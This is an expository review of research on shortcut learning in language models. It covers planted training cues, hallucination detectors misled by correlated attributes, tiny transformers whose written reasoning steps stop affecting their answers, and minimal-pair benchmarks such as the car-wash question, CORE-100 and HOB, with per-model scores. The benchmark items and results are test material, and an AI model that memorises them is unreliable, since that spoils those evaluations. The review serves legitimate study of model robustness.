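The neutral wording makes these results harder to interpret. Suppose a training set contains several facts about Mozart. A sentence that says only that Mozart is associated with a missing word doesn't indicate whether the answer should be a city, a profession or a language. The sentence pattern may be the only clue, and a model that uses it has learned the data correctly. Shaib and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it doesn't match the original pair, but if the pattern always went with genres in training,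 a genre is a sensible answer. The experiment is convincing evidence that models can learn sentence patterns and rely on them when the words change, but less convincing evidence that this reliance overrides a clear instruction.

### The same test on finished models

To test models they had not trained, Shaib and colleagues used FlanV2, a collection of instructions built from fixed templates. They paired each input with every available template for the task. They counted a combination as familiar if the model answered correctly and as unfamiliar if it did not. They then replaced words in the templates with synonyms and tested the models again.

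| Model | Sentiment of tweets: familiar → unfamiliar | Relation between two sentences: familiar → unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.61 → 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.53 → 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.44 → 0.21 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.84 → 0.81 |

Three of the four models did much worse on the unfamiliar combinations. But some of that gap follows from the way the researchers sorted the combinations. If a template is confusing, the model fails with the original wording, so the combination counts as unfamiliar, and the model will probably fail with synonyms too. This would happen even if the model had never linked a sentence pattern to a subject.

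By the paper's criteria, a model that relies on sentence patterns should also score highly on familiar combinations when the words are replaced with antonyms or random words. OLMo-2-7B did not do this on the tweets, where it scored 0.46 with antonyms and 0.15 with random words. GPT-4o fits the expected pattern better on the sentence pairs, scoring 0.89 with both, though strangely it scored only 0.44 with synonyms. Llama-4-Maverick's scores barely changed on the sentence pairs, which the researchers attribute to memorisation.

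OLMo-2 is also the only one of these models known to have trained on the two datasets, so Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative. They did not test reasoning models. The planted experiment is therefore much stronger evidence than these tests on finished models.

### Which of two cues wins

As the last section showed, when two features always agree in the training data, the data cannot determine which one a model learns. To find out what does, researchers in 2026 tested 37 features of text against each other in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. In one experiment, they fine-tuned it to separate Spanish passages containing code from English passages of ordinary prose. When they then gave it Spanish prose and English passages containing code, it sorted them by language.

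The features ranged from capital letters and formal style to harmful advice and lying. The researchers had 663 usable pairs of features and trained on both possible pairings of each, for a total of 1,326 contests. They gave every feature a strength score, like a chess rating. The difference between two scores predicts how firmly the model follows the stronger feature. When they predicted each pair's winner from all the other pairs, they were right 92.4% of the time. The fine-tuning rankings were similar in four other models of up to 32 billion weights, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.92 on a sample of 100 pairs.

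The language of the passage and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) were among the weakest. In one case, the model was trained on data in which lies always came in emotional language and truths in a flat tone. It then classified a flat passage by its tone, although every sentence in it was false, including one claiming that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides. A lie detector would have the same serious problem if the lies in its training examples happened to share a style.

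A single strength score for each feature doesn't fully predict which one the model learns. When the researchers trained the model to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, it learned to use mood. When they swapped the moods, so that the confident passages were sad and the hedged ones happy, it learned to use confidence. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved the fine-tuned model towards it, though for hard features like lying this worked well only in a 27B model. The evidence is somewhat provisional, since AI agents did much of the coding and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers thought it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions was wrong, but put the chance that the overall story holds at around 80%.

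### Does the kind of classifier matter?

Most text classifiers are discriminative, meaning they estimate P(label | text), the probability of each label given the text. A generative classifier instead estimates P(text | label), the probability of the whole text given each label, and combines this with how common the label is. Some researchers hoped this would discourage shortcuts, because the model has to account for the entire input and not only the part that most easily predicts the label. The supporting evidence came mainly from images.

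Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, found the opposite. They trained a discriminative network with 17,410 weights and a generative one with 18,440 on artificial data, using the same optimiser. The data had a core feature, several noise inputs and a cue that agreed with the label 90% of the time. The generative network had lower worst-group accuracy at every amount of data. Its worst-group accuracy fell almost to chance as the researchers added noise inputs, while the discriminative network's barely changed. A pair of small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) behaved similarly. Kasa and colleagues' explanation is that a generative model has to learn everything that goes with a label, including the cue, and then gives low probability to a text that breaks the usual combination.

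They also planted a cue in real text. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rewrite sentences from film reviews, most of the positive ones in Gen Z slang and most of the negative ones in mock-Shakespearean English. When 90% of the sentences followed this rule, a generative version of GPT-2 scored close to 0% on its worst group. BERT, used as a discriminative classifier, scored about 27%, still far below the 50% expected from guessing. Both had overall accuracy of around 90%, presumably on a test with the same mix of groups as the training data. If the styles were assigned at random, each group would make up about a quarter of the test, and a model that scored zero on one group could average at most 75%.

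This comparison is less controlled than the artificial one, since BERT and GPT-2 differ in design, size and pre-training. The same applies to a test on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic. Mentions of religion, race, gender or sexuality act as natural cues in this dataset. Pretrained BERT scored 93.0% on average and 44.8% on its worst group, compared with 88.3% and 32.8% for the generative GPT-2. The smallest generative model scored 0% on its worst group, but probably not because of a shortcut, since its average scores match those of a classifier that labels every comment as non-toxic.

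Kasa and colleagues also tried an intermediate version of GPT-2, which learns to predict the text followed by its label and then, when used as a classifier, predicts only the label. This is roughly how people use a chat assistant when they give it a text and ask for a category. When trained from scratch at the two larger sizes, this version had the highest worst-group accuracy in the comparison, 52.9% and 54.0%, against 43.3% and 42.2% for BERT. With pre-trained weights, however, it scored 40.6%, slightly below BERT. The poor results of the purely generative classifiers therefore do not necessarily apply to chat assistants, even though both predict text.

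### Confident false statements

A shortcut can also supply a fact that a model never learned. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, invented 20,000 people, each with a date of birth, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and an employer's city. They linked surnames to particular values of these attributes, so that a person's attribute followed from the surname with probability ρ and was otherwise drawn at random. They trained models of 100 million to a billion weights on texts describing half of these people, then asked the models about people who were not in the training texts.

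When asked for the city of a person it has never heard of, the model should answer "I don't know". Many methods for detecting false statements rely on the model's uncertainty, which is reasonable when no link has been planted. If 100 cities are equally likely, the model should give each about 1%. But if a link between surname and city is planted with ρ = 0.9, the model should give about 90% to the city linked to the person's surname, so its answer looks as certain as a remembered fact.

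Wang and colleagues tested five kinds of detector, including measures of how spread out the model's predictions are and a probe trained on its internal activity. Some worked well at ρ = 0, but their performance fell sharply as ρ rose. The same happened when they taught the profiles to SmolLM2-1.7B, which had already been pre-trained on ordinary text.

They also trained models to answer "I don't know" to questions about unfamiliar people. As ρ rose, the models gave this answer less often and recalled facts about familiar people less accurately. Larger models did no better within the range tested.

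The 90% is the right probability for a random person with that surname, just as 68% was the right probability for an apparent casual complaint in the review data. A confidence-based detector cannot pick out the one person in ten whose birthplace breaks the rule, because nothing in the question distinguishes that person from the other nine.

The team proved a version of this for kernel regression, a simpler method that can approximate very wide neural networks. In one region of their data, a cue determines the label 99% of the time, and in the other the labels are assigned by coin flip. With enough data, and under some technical conditions, a model that fits every training example and still generalises gives unseen cases in the first region a confidence of almost 0.98, on a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means certainty. Any fixed confidence threshold below that will miss the model's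 errors on these cases. A model that only memorised its training examples would be easy to check because it would have no confidence about new cases, but it would also be useless for them.

To look for the same effect outside the invented profiles, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models the factual questions in SimpleQA. They measured how often the things named in a question and in the model's usual answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. When this overlap was greater, the models were more confident and repeated their answer more consistently, even when it was wrong. In the group with the greatest overlap, most detectors did barely better than chance on the two smaller models. These results are suggestive, but the researchers did not plant the correlations. Things often appear together because they really are related, so overlap is only a rough measure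 of how strong a misleading cue is.

### Skipping the written steps

Language models often write out reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but the answer need not depend on those steps. To study when it does, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained tiny transformers on two-step arithmetic in which results wrap around at 97. Given 2 × 9 − 19, for example, the model writes the intermediate step, 18 − 19, and then the answer, 96.

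The researchers tested for skipping by replacing the 18 with a random number. The answer should change if the model works from the written step, but not if it calculates straight from the problem. Before training, they had corrupted some of the problems and intermediate steps to imitate errors in real text. When few steps were corrupted, the models learned to use them. Above a certain error rate in the steps, which depended on how noisy the problems were, the models largely ignored the steps.

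In a run with errors in 1% of the problems and 10% of the steps, the model first relied on the written step, which needs only one more operation. It later switched to the original problem, which needs two operations but was more often correct. In between, it became less certain, especially when the problem and the step implied different answers. This is the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy from the last section, except that here the simple rule is the desirable one. When the researchers added another operation to make the problem harder to solve in one go, the models kept using the steps at higher error rates.

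A further experiment added a shortcut by changing the problems to the form (a − b) × c or (a + b) × c, with results taken modulo 38. According to the paper, the answer is likely to be 0 when c is 0, 2 or 19, so a model could guess it without first computing a − b or a + b. The researchers conclude that models skip this step more often on these problems.

Arithmetic alone could produce that finding. If c is 0, the answer is always 0, so replacing the number in the intermediate step changes nothing, even for a model that follows every step perfectly. If c is 19, the answer stays the same half the time, and if c is 2, about 5% of the time. Such a model would therefore keep its answer in about 52% of the shortcut problems but only about 8% of all problems. The value 2 is a weak shortcut, since it gives an answer of 0 in only one case in 19. The paper's other measure, how often a right answer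 follows a wrong step, has the same weakness.

The experiments with corrupted steps don't have this problem, because changing the intermediate number in them always changes the correct result. They give good evidence that training can produce steps that don't affect the answer. The evidence that shortcuts make this worse is weak. Also, Wang and colleagues studied only next-word training in very small models, not the reinforcement learning that developers use for reasoning models.

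### Cues in the prompt

Researchers can plant a correlation in the solved examples in a prompt, without training the model. Ruixiang Tang and colleagues did this in 2023, and many others have since. According to the survey by Song and colleagues, the cue can be almost anything, including a letter, a number, a negation, a repeated sentence or a category of words. For example, if sentences about cities are labeled negative and sentences about countries positive, a model may label a sentence about a new city as negative. If most of the example answers are "A", the model also becomes more likely to answer "A".

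Several experiments in the survey found larger models more susceptible to such cues, which seems to contradict the older finding that larger models are more robust. Larger models may be more susceptible because they are better at learning from a prompt. A small model that hardly uses the examples in its prompt can't pick up a misleading pattern from them. Qwen3-1.7B seems to be such a model. When the researchers in the feature contests moved the correlated examples into the prompt, it could barely do the classification, and the winning features had margins about one-sixth as large as after fine-tuning. Song and colleagues wrote their survey in 2024, so it can't show how the newest models behave.

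### From planted cues to real ones

Planting a shortcut can establish cause, which data from actual use rarely can. In the actor experiment, the film reviews were the same in all three versions except for the name, so no hidden difference between them could explain why the effect grew with the number of planted examples.

But the researchers also chose how strong the correlations were, and mostly chose strong ones. The actor names were perfectly reliable in the main experiment, each kind of fact had one sentence pattern, and the cues in the feature contests always matched the label. The surname and style experiments covered a range of strengths, but the most dramatic results came from correlations of around 90%. The weakest cue in the actor experiment, reliable 80% of the time and present in about 25 reviews, lowered performance by only 4 points. A real dataset may contain thousands of weak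 correlations and few strong ones, or the reverse.

To find such correlations in real training data, someone would have to count how often particular cues occur with particular answers. That is difficult for subtle cues such as sentence patterns, and often impossible for commercial models. Shaib and colleagues could not confirm whether GPT-4o had trained on the instruction collection they used to test it. Most of the experiments that planted a shortcut also involved narrow fine-tuning of fairly small models, whereas a large model's pre-training data may contain many cases where a given correlation does not hold. The experiments therefore cannot be used to estimate how many shortcuts a deployed assistant has. Estimating that requires tests that work without the training data, such as changing one fact in a prompt and checking whether the answer changes with it.

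## Paired tests on finished models

In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get his car washed. All four recommended walking, as Heejin Jo recounts in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. Opper AI then put the question to 53 models, and only five answered correctly across repeated trials, according to *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

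The short distance is a spurious cue. It usually goes with the advice to walk, but it doesn't determine the answer when the errand requires the car. Li and colleagues point out that even a right answer is ambiguous. A model may recommend driving because the car has to come along, or because it recommends driving whenever someone asks this kind of question. Counting right answers to similar questions is therefore an imperfect way to measure this failure.

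A minimal pair, two prompts that differ in one fact, can show whether a model that recommends driving to the car wash took account of the car or has a fixed preference for driving. If the second prompt says the user only wants to buy a gift card there, walking becomes the better choice. A model that took account of the car should change its answer, while one with a fixed preference will still recommend driving. The method also works for other edits, such as a new sentence pattern or one changed detail in a patient's request for health advice.

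### Scoring a pair

Each scenario offers a convenient action, such as walking, and a more demanding one, such as driving. In the Active version an unstated requirement makes the demanding action right, and in the Removed version one edit takes the requirement away. Let p_A be the probability that a model chooses the demanding action in the Active version, and p_R the probability that it chooses the same action in the Removed version. Selectivity is the difference:

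S = p_A − p_R

Selectivity is 1 for a model that always follows the edited fact. A model that always recommends driving gets every Active question right, but its selectivity is 0 because p_A = p_R = 1.

There are two ways to go wrong. Over-activation (OA = p_R) means choosing the demanding action when nothing requires it, and under-activation (UA = 1 − p_A) means missing the requirement when it applies. The average accuracy over the two versions, which Li and colleagues call selective balanced accuracy (SBA), is

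SBA = ½ × [p_A + (1 − p_R)] = ½ × (1 + S)

An ordinary benchmark of trick questions reports only p_A. Subtracting SBA from it shows by how much that figure flatters a model:

p_A − SBA = ½ × [p_R − (1 − p_A)] = ½ × (OA − UA)

On the 100 pairs described below, Claude Opus 4.6 had p_A = 1.00 and p_R = 0.18, which gives a selectivity of about 0.82 and an SBA of 0.91. Its perfect score on the Active questions was 0.09 higher than its SBA, a gap equal to half its over-activation rate. The two scores would have matched if its two error rates had been equal.

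Active questions are all conflict cases, because the convenient cue always points to the wrong answer. On a test with only Active questions, a model could therefore score well by using a new shortcut, "always choose the demanding action". Worst-group accuracy would reveal this shortcut, because the Removed questions are scored as a second subgroup. Opus 4.6 had an accuracy of 0.82 on the Removed questions.

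### The same errand at fourteen distances

Li and colleagues first studied seven models whose weights are public, which let them read off the exact probability of each answer. They cut the models off before any reasoning, at the point where the answer begins, and computed

score = ln P(walk) − ln P(drive)

With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models had positive scores, which favour walking, in all six wordings of the question. Together, these six models got 9 of 108 prompts right across the car wash and two similar errands (filling the tank at a petrol station and replacing a flat tyre at a tyre shop). The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of 18 right.

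The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they also asked about trips to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. If the need for the car determined the answer, the score for the car wash would be negative at every distance.

| Model | Coffee, 10 m | Car wash, 10 m | Average effect of the requirement | Car wash: first distance that favours driving |
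|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

In the six failing models, the car-wash score turned negative only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The requirement lowered the score but didn't decide the answer, and at short range the distance outweighed it. GPT-OSS-120B was right mainly because it hardly favoured walking even for coffee 10 metres away. The requirement moved Qwen3-4B's score four times as far, and Qwen3-4B still recommended walking. (Different models' scores may not be on quite the same scale, so this comparison is rough.)

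Li and colleagues also emphasise that the car-wash and coffee curves had similar shapes, with correlations of at least 0.80 for every model and errand. This is weaker evidence, because a correlation does not depend on how high or steep the curves are. A model could sensibly favour driving to the car wash at every distance, and more strongly at longer distances, and its curve would still resemble the coffee curve in shape. Similarly, when the researchers varied a price, or the distance someone had to carry a heavy purchase, most models chose correctly at every value even though the curves remained correlated.

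The researchers also blanked out or replaced the phrases for the goal and the distance. The relative size of the two effects depended so much on the replacement text that the researchers treat this result as qualitative.

### Which requirements models miss

Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), to see how common the failure is, and had 14 models answer them in free text. In 142 of the prompts, a tempting cue conflicts with one of five kinds of requirement.

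| Requirement | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence: an object must be at the destination | The car at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedural: a step or opening time stands in the way | The shop is closed | 81.7% |
| Scope: the service doesn't offer what the user needs | Tyre repair at a petrol station | 83.9% |
| Capability: the means can't do the job | Carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
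| Validity: a precondition fails | Driving on a flat tyre | 93.3% |

Average accuracy on these prompts was 84.2%, and presence was the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models. GPT-OSS-120B, which had done so well on the car-wash wordings, got only 31.7% of the presence questions right, the second-lowest score. Its success on one famous question was a poor guide to the rest of the family. (In HOB it could also write before answering, so the two results are not strictly comparable.)

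Stronger cues lowered accuracy more. In 19 scenarios with three versions of the cue, such as "literally 50 meters" and "about 2 miles", average accuracy was 70.0% with the strong cue, 76.1% with the medium one and 84.3% with the weak one.

HOB also contains 141 prompts rewritten to remove the requirement. Average accuracy on these was 73.9%, and 11 of the 14 models did worse on them than on the original prompts. This suggests that some right answers on the originals came from a general preference for the demanding action. But other changes in wording could explain the drop, since the two versions differed in length by about ten words on average and only 4 of 100 audited pairs were close enough to count as minimal pairs.

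### One hundred minimal pairs

The team therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios whose paired versions are much more closely matched. In one, the edit replaces "couch" with "lamp", so the item is no longer too heavy to carry. The two versions of a scenario differ in length by at most two words. Five of 22 annotators judged each version, and a scenario qualified only if at least four of the five agreed on the better action and the edit changed which action was better. Ten models then chose between two labelled options, seven times per prompt. Li and colleagues had registered their main analysis in advance.

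| Model | Active (p_A) | Removed (p_R) | Selectivity | SBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
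| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

All ten models over-activated more often than they under-activated, so accuracy on the Active questions overstated their performance by 0.04 to 0.11. The models also ranked differently on SBA. Opus 4.6 fell from first on the Active questions to fourth, while DeepSeek R1 rose from fifth to second. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was as selective as the human raters, and the human figure is optimistic because the same ratings were used to choose the scenarios.

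Models differed in the kinds of error they made. Opus 4.6 chose the demanding action in both versions of 19 scenarios, and there was no scenario where it mostly chose the convenient action in both. Llama 4 Scout chose the demanding action in both versions of 39 scenarios and mostly chose the convenient action in both versions of 19. Making both models more cautious would help Llama in some cases but would only make Opus worse.

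The misses were concentrated in the 16 presence scenarios, where the models chose the demanding action 73% of the time, compared with 92% or more for every other kind of requirement. When someone wanted new tyres fitted on a car at a shop across the street, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. Results on the presence scenarios varied widely by model. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time, GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time, and Llama 4 Scout was right 28% of the time. Some models may have seen the viral question in training, which could inflate these scores.

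Over-activation was about equally common for all five kinds of requirement. Its seriousness is debatable, because someone who drives 50 metres for a gift card still gets the card, while someone who walks to the car wash without the car has wasted the trip. SBA weights both errors equally, which is right for measuring whether a model follows the fact but not necessarily for measuring how useful its advice is.

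Other results suggest that the models often had the relevant knowledge. Li and colleagues added a clause stating the prerequisite, for example that the couch is far too heavy to carry, and compared it with an irrelevant clause about the couch's fabric cover. The useful clause raised accuracy by 16 points for Llama 4 Scout and 12 points for GPT-OSS-120B, both of which had missed many prerequisites, but models that rarely missed them gained little.

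Automatic graders can make errors similar to those of the models they grade. In a separate check, GPT-5.4 graded responses to CORE-100 using notes on each scenario's requirement. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers to Removed questions as wrong, because the notes still described the requirement that the edit had removed. When the notes contained only the question and the right answer, its grades agreed with the recorded choices in all 480 cases.

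### Prompts that seem to help

A prompt that makes a model more cautious everywhere will raise its score on Active questions even if the model identifies no more requirements. To check for this, Li and colleagues tested three instructions on four models: think step by step, list the necessary conditions first, or break the goal into steps. After correction for multiple tests, only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved selectivity, which rose by 0.04 when DeepSeek R1 was told to break the goal into steps. Half of the estimates were negative.

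For GPT-5.4, listing the conditions left Active accuracy almost unchanged but raised over-activation by 0.05. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most salient thing in the prompt was unavailable, raised DeepSeek R1's over-activation by 0.31 and lowered its selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53. Its Active accuracy hardly changed, so a test with only Active questions would not have shown the harm.

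On HOB, by contrast, listing the conditions had raised the share of all 500 prompts that a model got right in all ten attempts, by 9.0 points to 74.8% for GPT-5.4 and by 6.6 points to 57.8% for Llama 4 Scout. Llama's gain came entirely from prompts without the requirement, and its score on those with the requirement fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds, so a trade-off between them can't explain why its gain disappeared on CORE-100. The two tests also differ in format and grading, and Li and colleagues don't attribute the mismatch in results to any single cause. They tried only one wording of each instruction, so other prompts may work better.

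A single score on the car-wash question can be misleading. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a structured reasoning prompt called STAR made Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommend driving, the right answer, in all 100 trials. Every response also mentioned that the car had to be there, which is better evidence than the answer alone. Inside one longer prompt from a real product, the same instructions produced only 6 right answers in 20 trials. Only two of those six responses mentioned that the car had to be there, as did five of the 14 that failed to recommend driving. The experiment had no question to which the right answer was "walk", so it can't show whether the prompt made the model more selective.

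The same problem affects SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 everyday requests that cannot work, such as lighting a lighter 50 metres underwater. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that the best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in only 54.8% of cases. They had kept and rewritten requests that made a model fail, so, as they acknowledge, this figure does not estimate everyday error rates. They also found that short additions to the prompt closed much of the gap, but because every request is impossible, a prompt that made a model object to everything would get a perfect score.

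SaliTrap is more informative about the step between noticing a problem and acting on it. GLM-5.1 noticed the trap but went along with the request in 44.0% of cases, and avoided it in only 27.1%. Such models could often supply the missing common sense when Wu and colleagues asked about it without the surrounding task, which again suggests that they had the knowledge.

### When irrelevant text changes an answer

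Paired tests assume that the edited fact caused the change in the answer. That would be doubtful if models changed their answers after any edit. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed random strings of letters, usually about 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) long, in front of questions from four benchmarks. They asked each question 20 times without this text and 20 times with it, using ten different texts.

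For question i, let Δ_i be the model's accuracy with the irrelevant text minus its accuracy without it. The average of Δ_i is the change in the overall score. Gains and losses cancel in that average, so Zhang and colleagues also report two other measures:

- Instability is the average of |Δ_i|, the size of the change regardless of its direction.
- Worst-tail degradation is the average loss on the 10% of questions that suffer most.

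Suppose 5 questions out of 100 go from always right to always wrong, and 5 others do the reverse. The overall score doesn't change, but instability is 10% and worst-tail degradation is 50%. Real results on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, show a milder form of this pattern. The last two columns are corrected for random variation between repeated answers.

| Model | Accuracy without the text | Change in accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
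|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's overall score was exactly the same with and without 10,000 tokens of gibberish, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of the questions fell by about 20 points. By contrast, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's overall score rose by 8.5 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Even ten tokens of random letters caused some instability.

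A good average can mask this instability, as it can a shortcut error, but the instability is harder to predict. A shortcut pushes every case with the cue towards the same answer, so a developer who knows the cue can predict which cases will fail and how. The random letters favour no particular answer. They helped on some questions and hurt on others, and the affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. A question's ambiguity didn't predict the changes either. The model's uncertainty about a question partly predicted the size of the change, but not its direction.

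The changes are not purely random, though. For GPT-5.4, different kinds of irrelevant text, including web pages and earlier quiz questions, tended to affect some of the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro. These questions share no known property, so nobody can collect more examples of the subgroup or write a rule for it, but repeated testing can find the questions one by one.

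One changed answer in one scenario therefore proves little. CORE-100's results are more convincing because the changes consistently go in the expected direction. Llama 4 Scout's most frequent answer was wrong in 20 Active and 40 Removed versions. If these errors had fallen on scenarios at random, about 8 of the 100 scenarios (0.20 × 0.40) would have had errors in both versions, but only one did. The irrelevant clauses, such as those about fabric covers, also changed average accuracy by at most 0.023, although some changes in opposite directions could cancel out in the average.

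More reasoning reduced the instability but didn't eliminate it. When GPT-4.1 wrote out its steps on MMLU-Pro, its worst-tail degradation fell from 19.7% to 6.4%. GPT-5.4 improved greatly with a little reasoning compared with none, but raising the effort from medium to high didn't reduce its worst-tail degradation. At high effort, its calculation errors had largely disappeared, and the remaining failures mostly came from solving the wrong problem or applying the wrong rule.

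### An older test suite, scored as pairs

Two years earlier, *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* had tested chain of thought against shortcuts. It introduced Shortcut Suite, which covers six kinds of cue and mainly tests whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another. One test adds a phrase such as "and green is not red" to the second sentence of ordinary pairs. The phrase is true and doesn't change the right answer. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. With chain of thought, it still fell from 81.3% to 58.3%.

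Another cue is a second sentence that repeats a complete clause from the first. "The student waited" follows from many sentences that contain it, but not from one that begins "Unless the president saw the professor". The suite has equal numbers of cases where the clause follows and where it doesn't, and the researchers reported accuracy on each. We can calculate selectivity from these figures. Here it is the difference in how often a model answers "follows" between the two kinds of cases, which equals the sum of the two accuracies minus 1.

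| Model | Direct answer: follows / doesn't | Selectivity | Chain of thought: follows / doesn't | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7% / 80.0% | 0.77 | 96.0% / 94.0% | 0.90 |
| Gemini Pro | 77.9% / 47.2% | 0.25 | 74.9% / 58.9% | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.8% / 75.9% | 0.25 | 71.2% / 58.4% | 0.30 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 77.8% / 34.9% | 0.13 | 72.0% / 25.3% | −0.03 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 95.9% / 0.8% | −0.03 | 53.9% / 41.7% | −0.04 |

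The paper presents LLaMA2-13B's rise from 0.8% to 41.7% as a gain of 40.9 points from chain of thought. But its accuracy on the other half of the cases fell by 42 points. It went from answering "follows" almost every time to something close to guessing, and it was no better at telling the two kinds of case apart. GPT-4's improvement is real by this measure. (The two kinds of case use different sentences, so they are matched groups rather than minimal pairs.)

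The paper also reports that larger LLaMA2 models relied more on shortcuts unless they wrote out their reasoning. The effect was clearest when the prompt included three solved examples and the two sentences shared all their words. LLaMA2-70B was then right on 100% of the pairs where one sentence follows from the other and 3.6% of the pairs where it doesn't. The 7B model scored 66.5% and 75.3%.

These are old models. Newer ones often reason at length by default, but that has not removed the problem entirely. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) compared Gemini and DeepSeek with and without their thinking modes on plausible and implausible sentences, and Gemini still fell for shortcuts based on meaning in some of its reasoning traces. On CORE-100, telling models to think step by step changed selectivity by no more than 0.013 in any of the four models. DeepSeek R1, which reasons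 before every answer, still chose the demanding action in 12% of cases that didn't call for it.

### When a correlated attribute deserves some weight

In the car-wash pairs, the edited fact determines the answer, but many attributes only make an answer more or less likely. A patient's neighbourhood or occupation, for example, can be evidence of how ill the patient is without determining it. If editing such an attribute changes a model's decision, the change may be sound inference, just as relying on style was the most accurate policy for the original mix of beer reviews. Judging the model therefore requires knowing how large the change should be.

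Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, studied this with simulated patients. A model was given two patients, each described by numeric fields with clinical names, and chose which one should get priority. Some fields always contributed to a patient's true risk. Others, the proxies, varied with a group label that never appeared in the prompt. Wu and Xiao set how much the proxies contributed to the true risk, from nothing to about a third of its variance.

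To measure a model's reliance on the proxies, they replaced one patient's proxy values with those the same patient would have had in each group, and left everything else unchanged:

reliance = P(model picks the patient | proxies as in group 1) − P(model picks the patient | proxies as in group 0)

They compared this with the reliance of a Bayesian linear regression, a standard statistical method, fitted to the 80 solved examples in the model's prompt. Reliance well above the regression's counts as excess, and well below it as a shortfall.

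In the main test with twelve fields, the regression's average reliance on the proxies was zero when they carried no information. The models' average reliance was 21 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 25 for Qwen3.7-max and 29 for GPT-5.6 Terra. As the proxies became informative, the regression's reliance rose to 23 points, but the models' reliance hardly changed. For every point of increase in the regression's reliance, the pooled reliance of Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen rose by 0.05 points. In a repeated measurement, GPT-5.6 Terra's rose by 0.28 points.

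DeepSeek's reliance was 24 points when the regression's was zero, which is a serious error, and 21 points when the regression's was 23, which is close to sound inference. A test that recorded only whether the decision changed could not have shown this difference, because the model behaved almost identically in both cases.

The cause is uncertain for two reasons. First, a field named after a biomarker usually matters in medicine, so a model has some reason to give it weight before it sees any examples. Second, the models were generally bad at learning the rule. With twelve fields, Sonnet's ranking error was 27.8 points higher than the regression's. Sonnet's failure to adjust may therefore reflect a general difficulty learning numerical rules from a prompt, not one specific to group-linked fields.

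Part of the excess came from how the values were presented. Wu and Xiao sorted the uninformative proxy values into four bins and labelled them either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes. Both sets of labels carried the same information, but Qwen's reliance was 26.8 points with the levels and 10.1 with the codes, and Sonnet's was 8.6 and −1.5. GPT-5.6 Terra showed a smaller difference, and DeepSeek's result was too uncertain to show whether there was one. The models apparently treated a higher level as a sign of greater need, whether or not the examples supported that. Income bands and deprivation scores are also ordered, and they often differ between groups.

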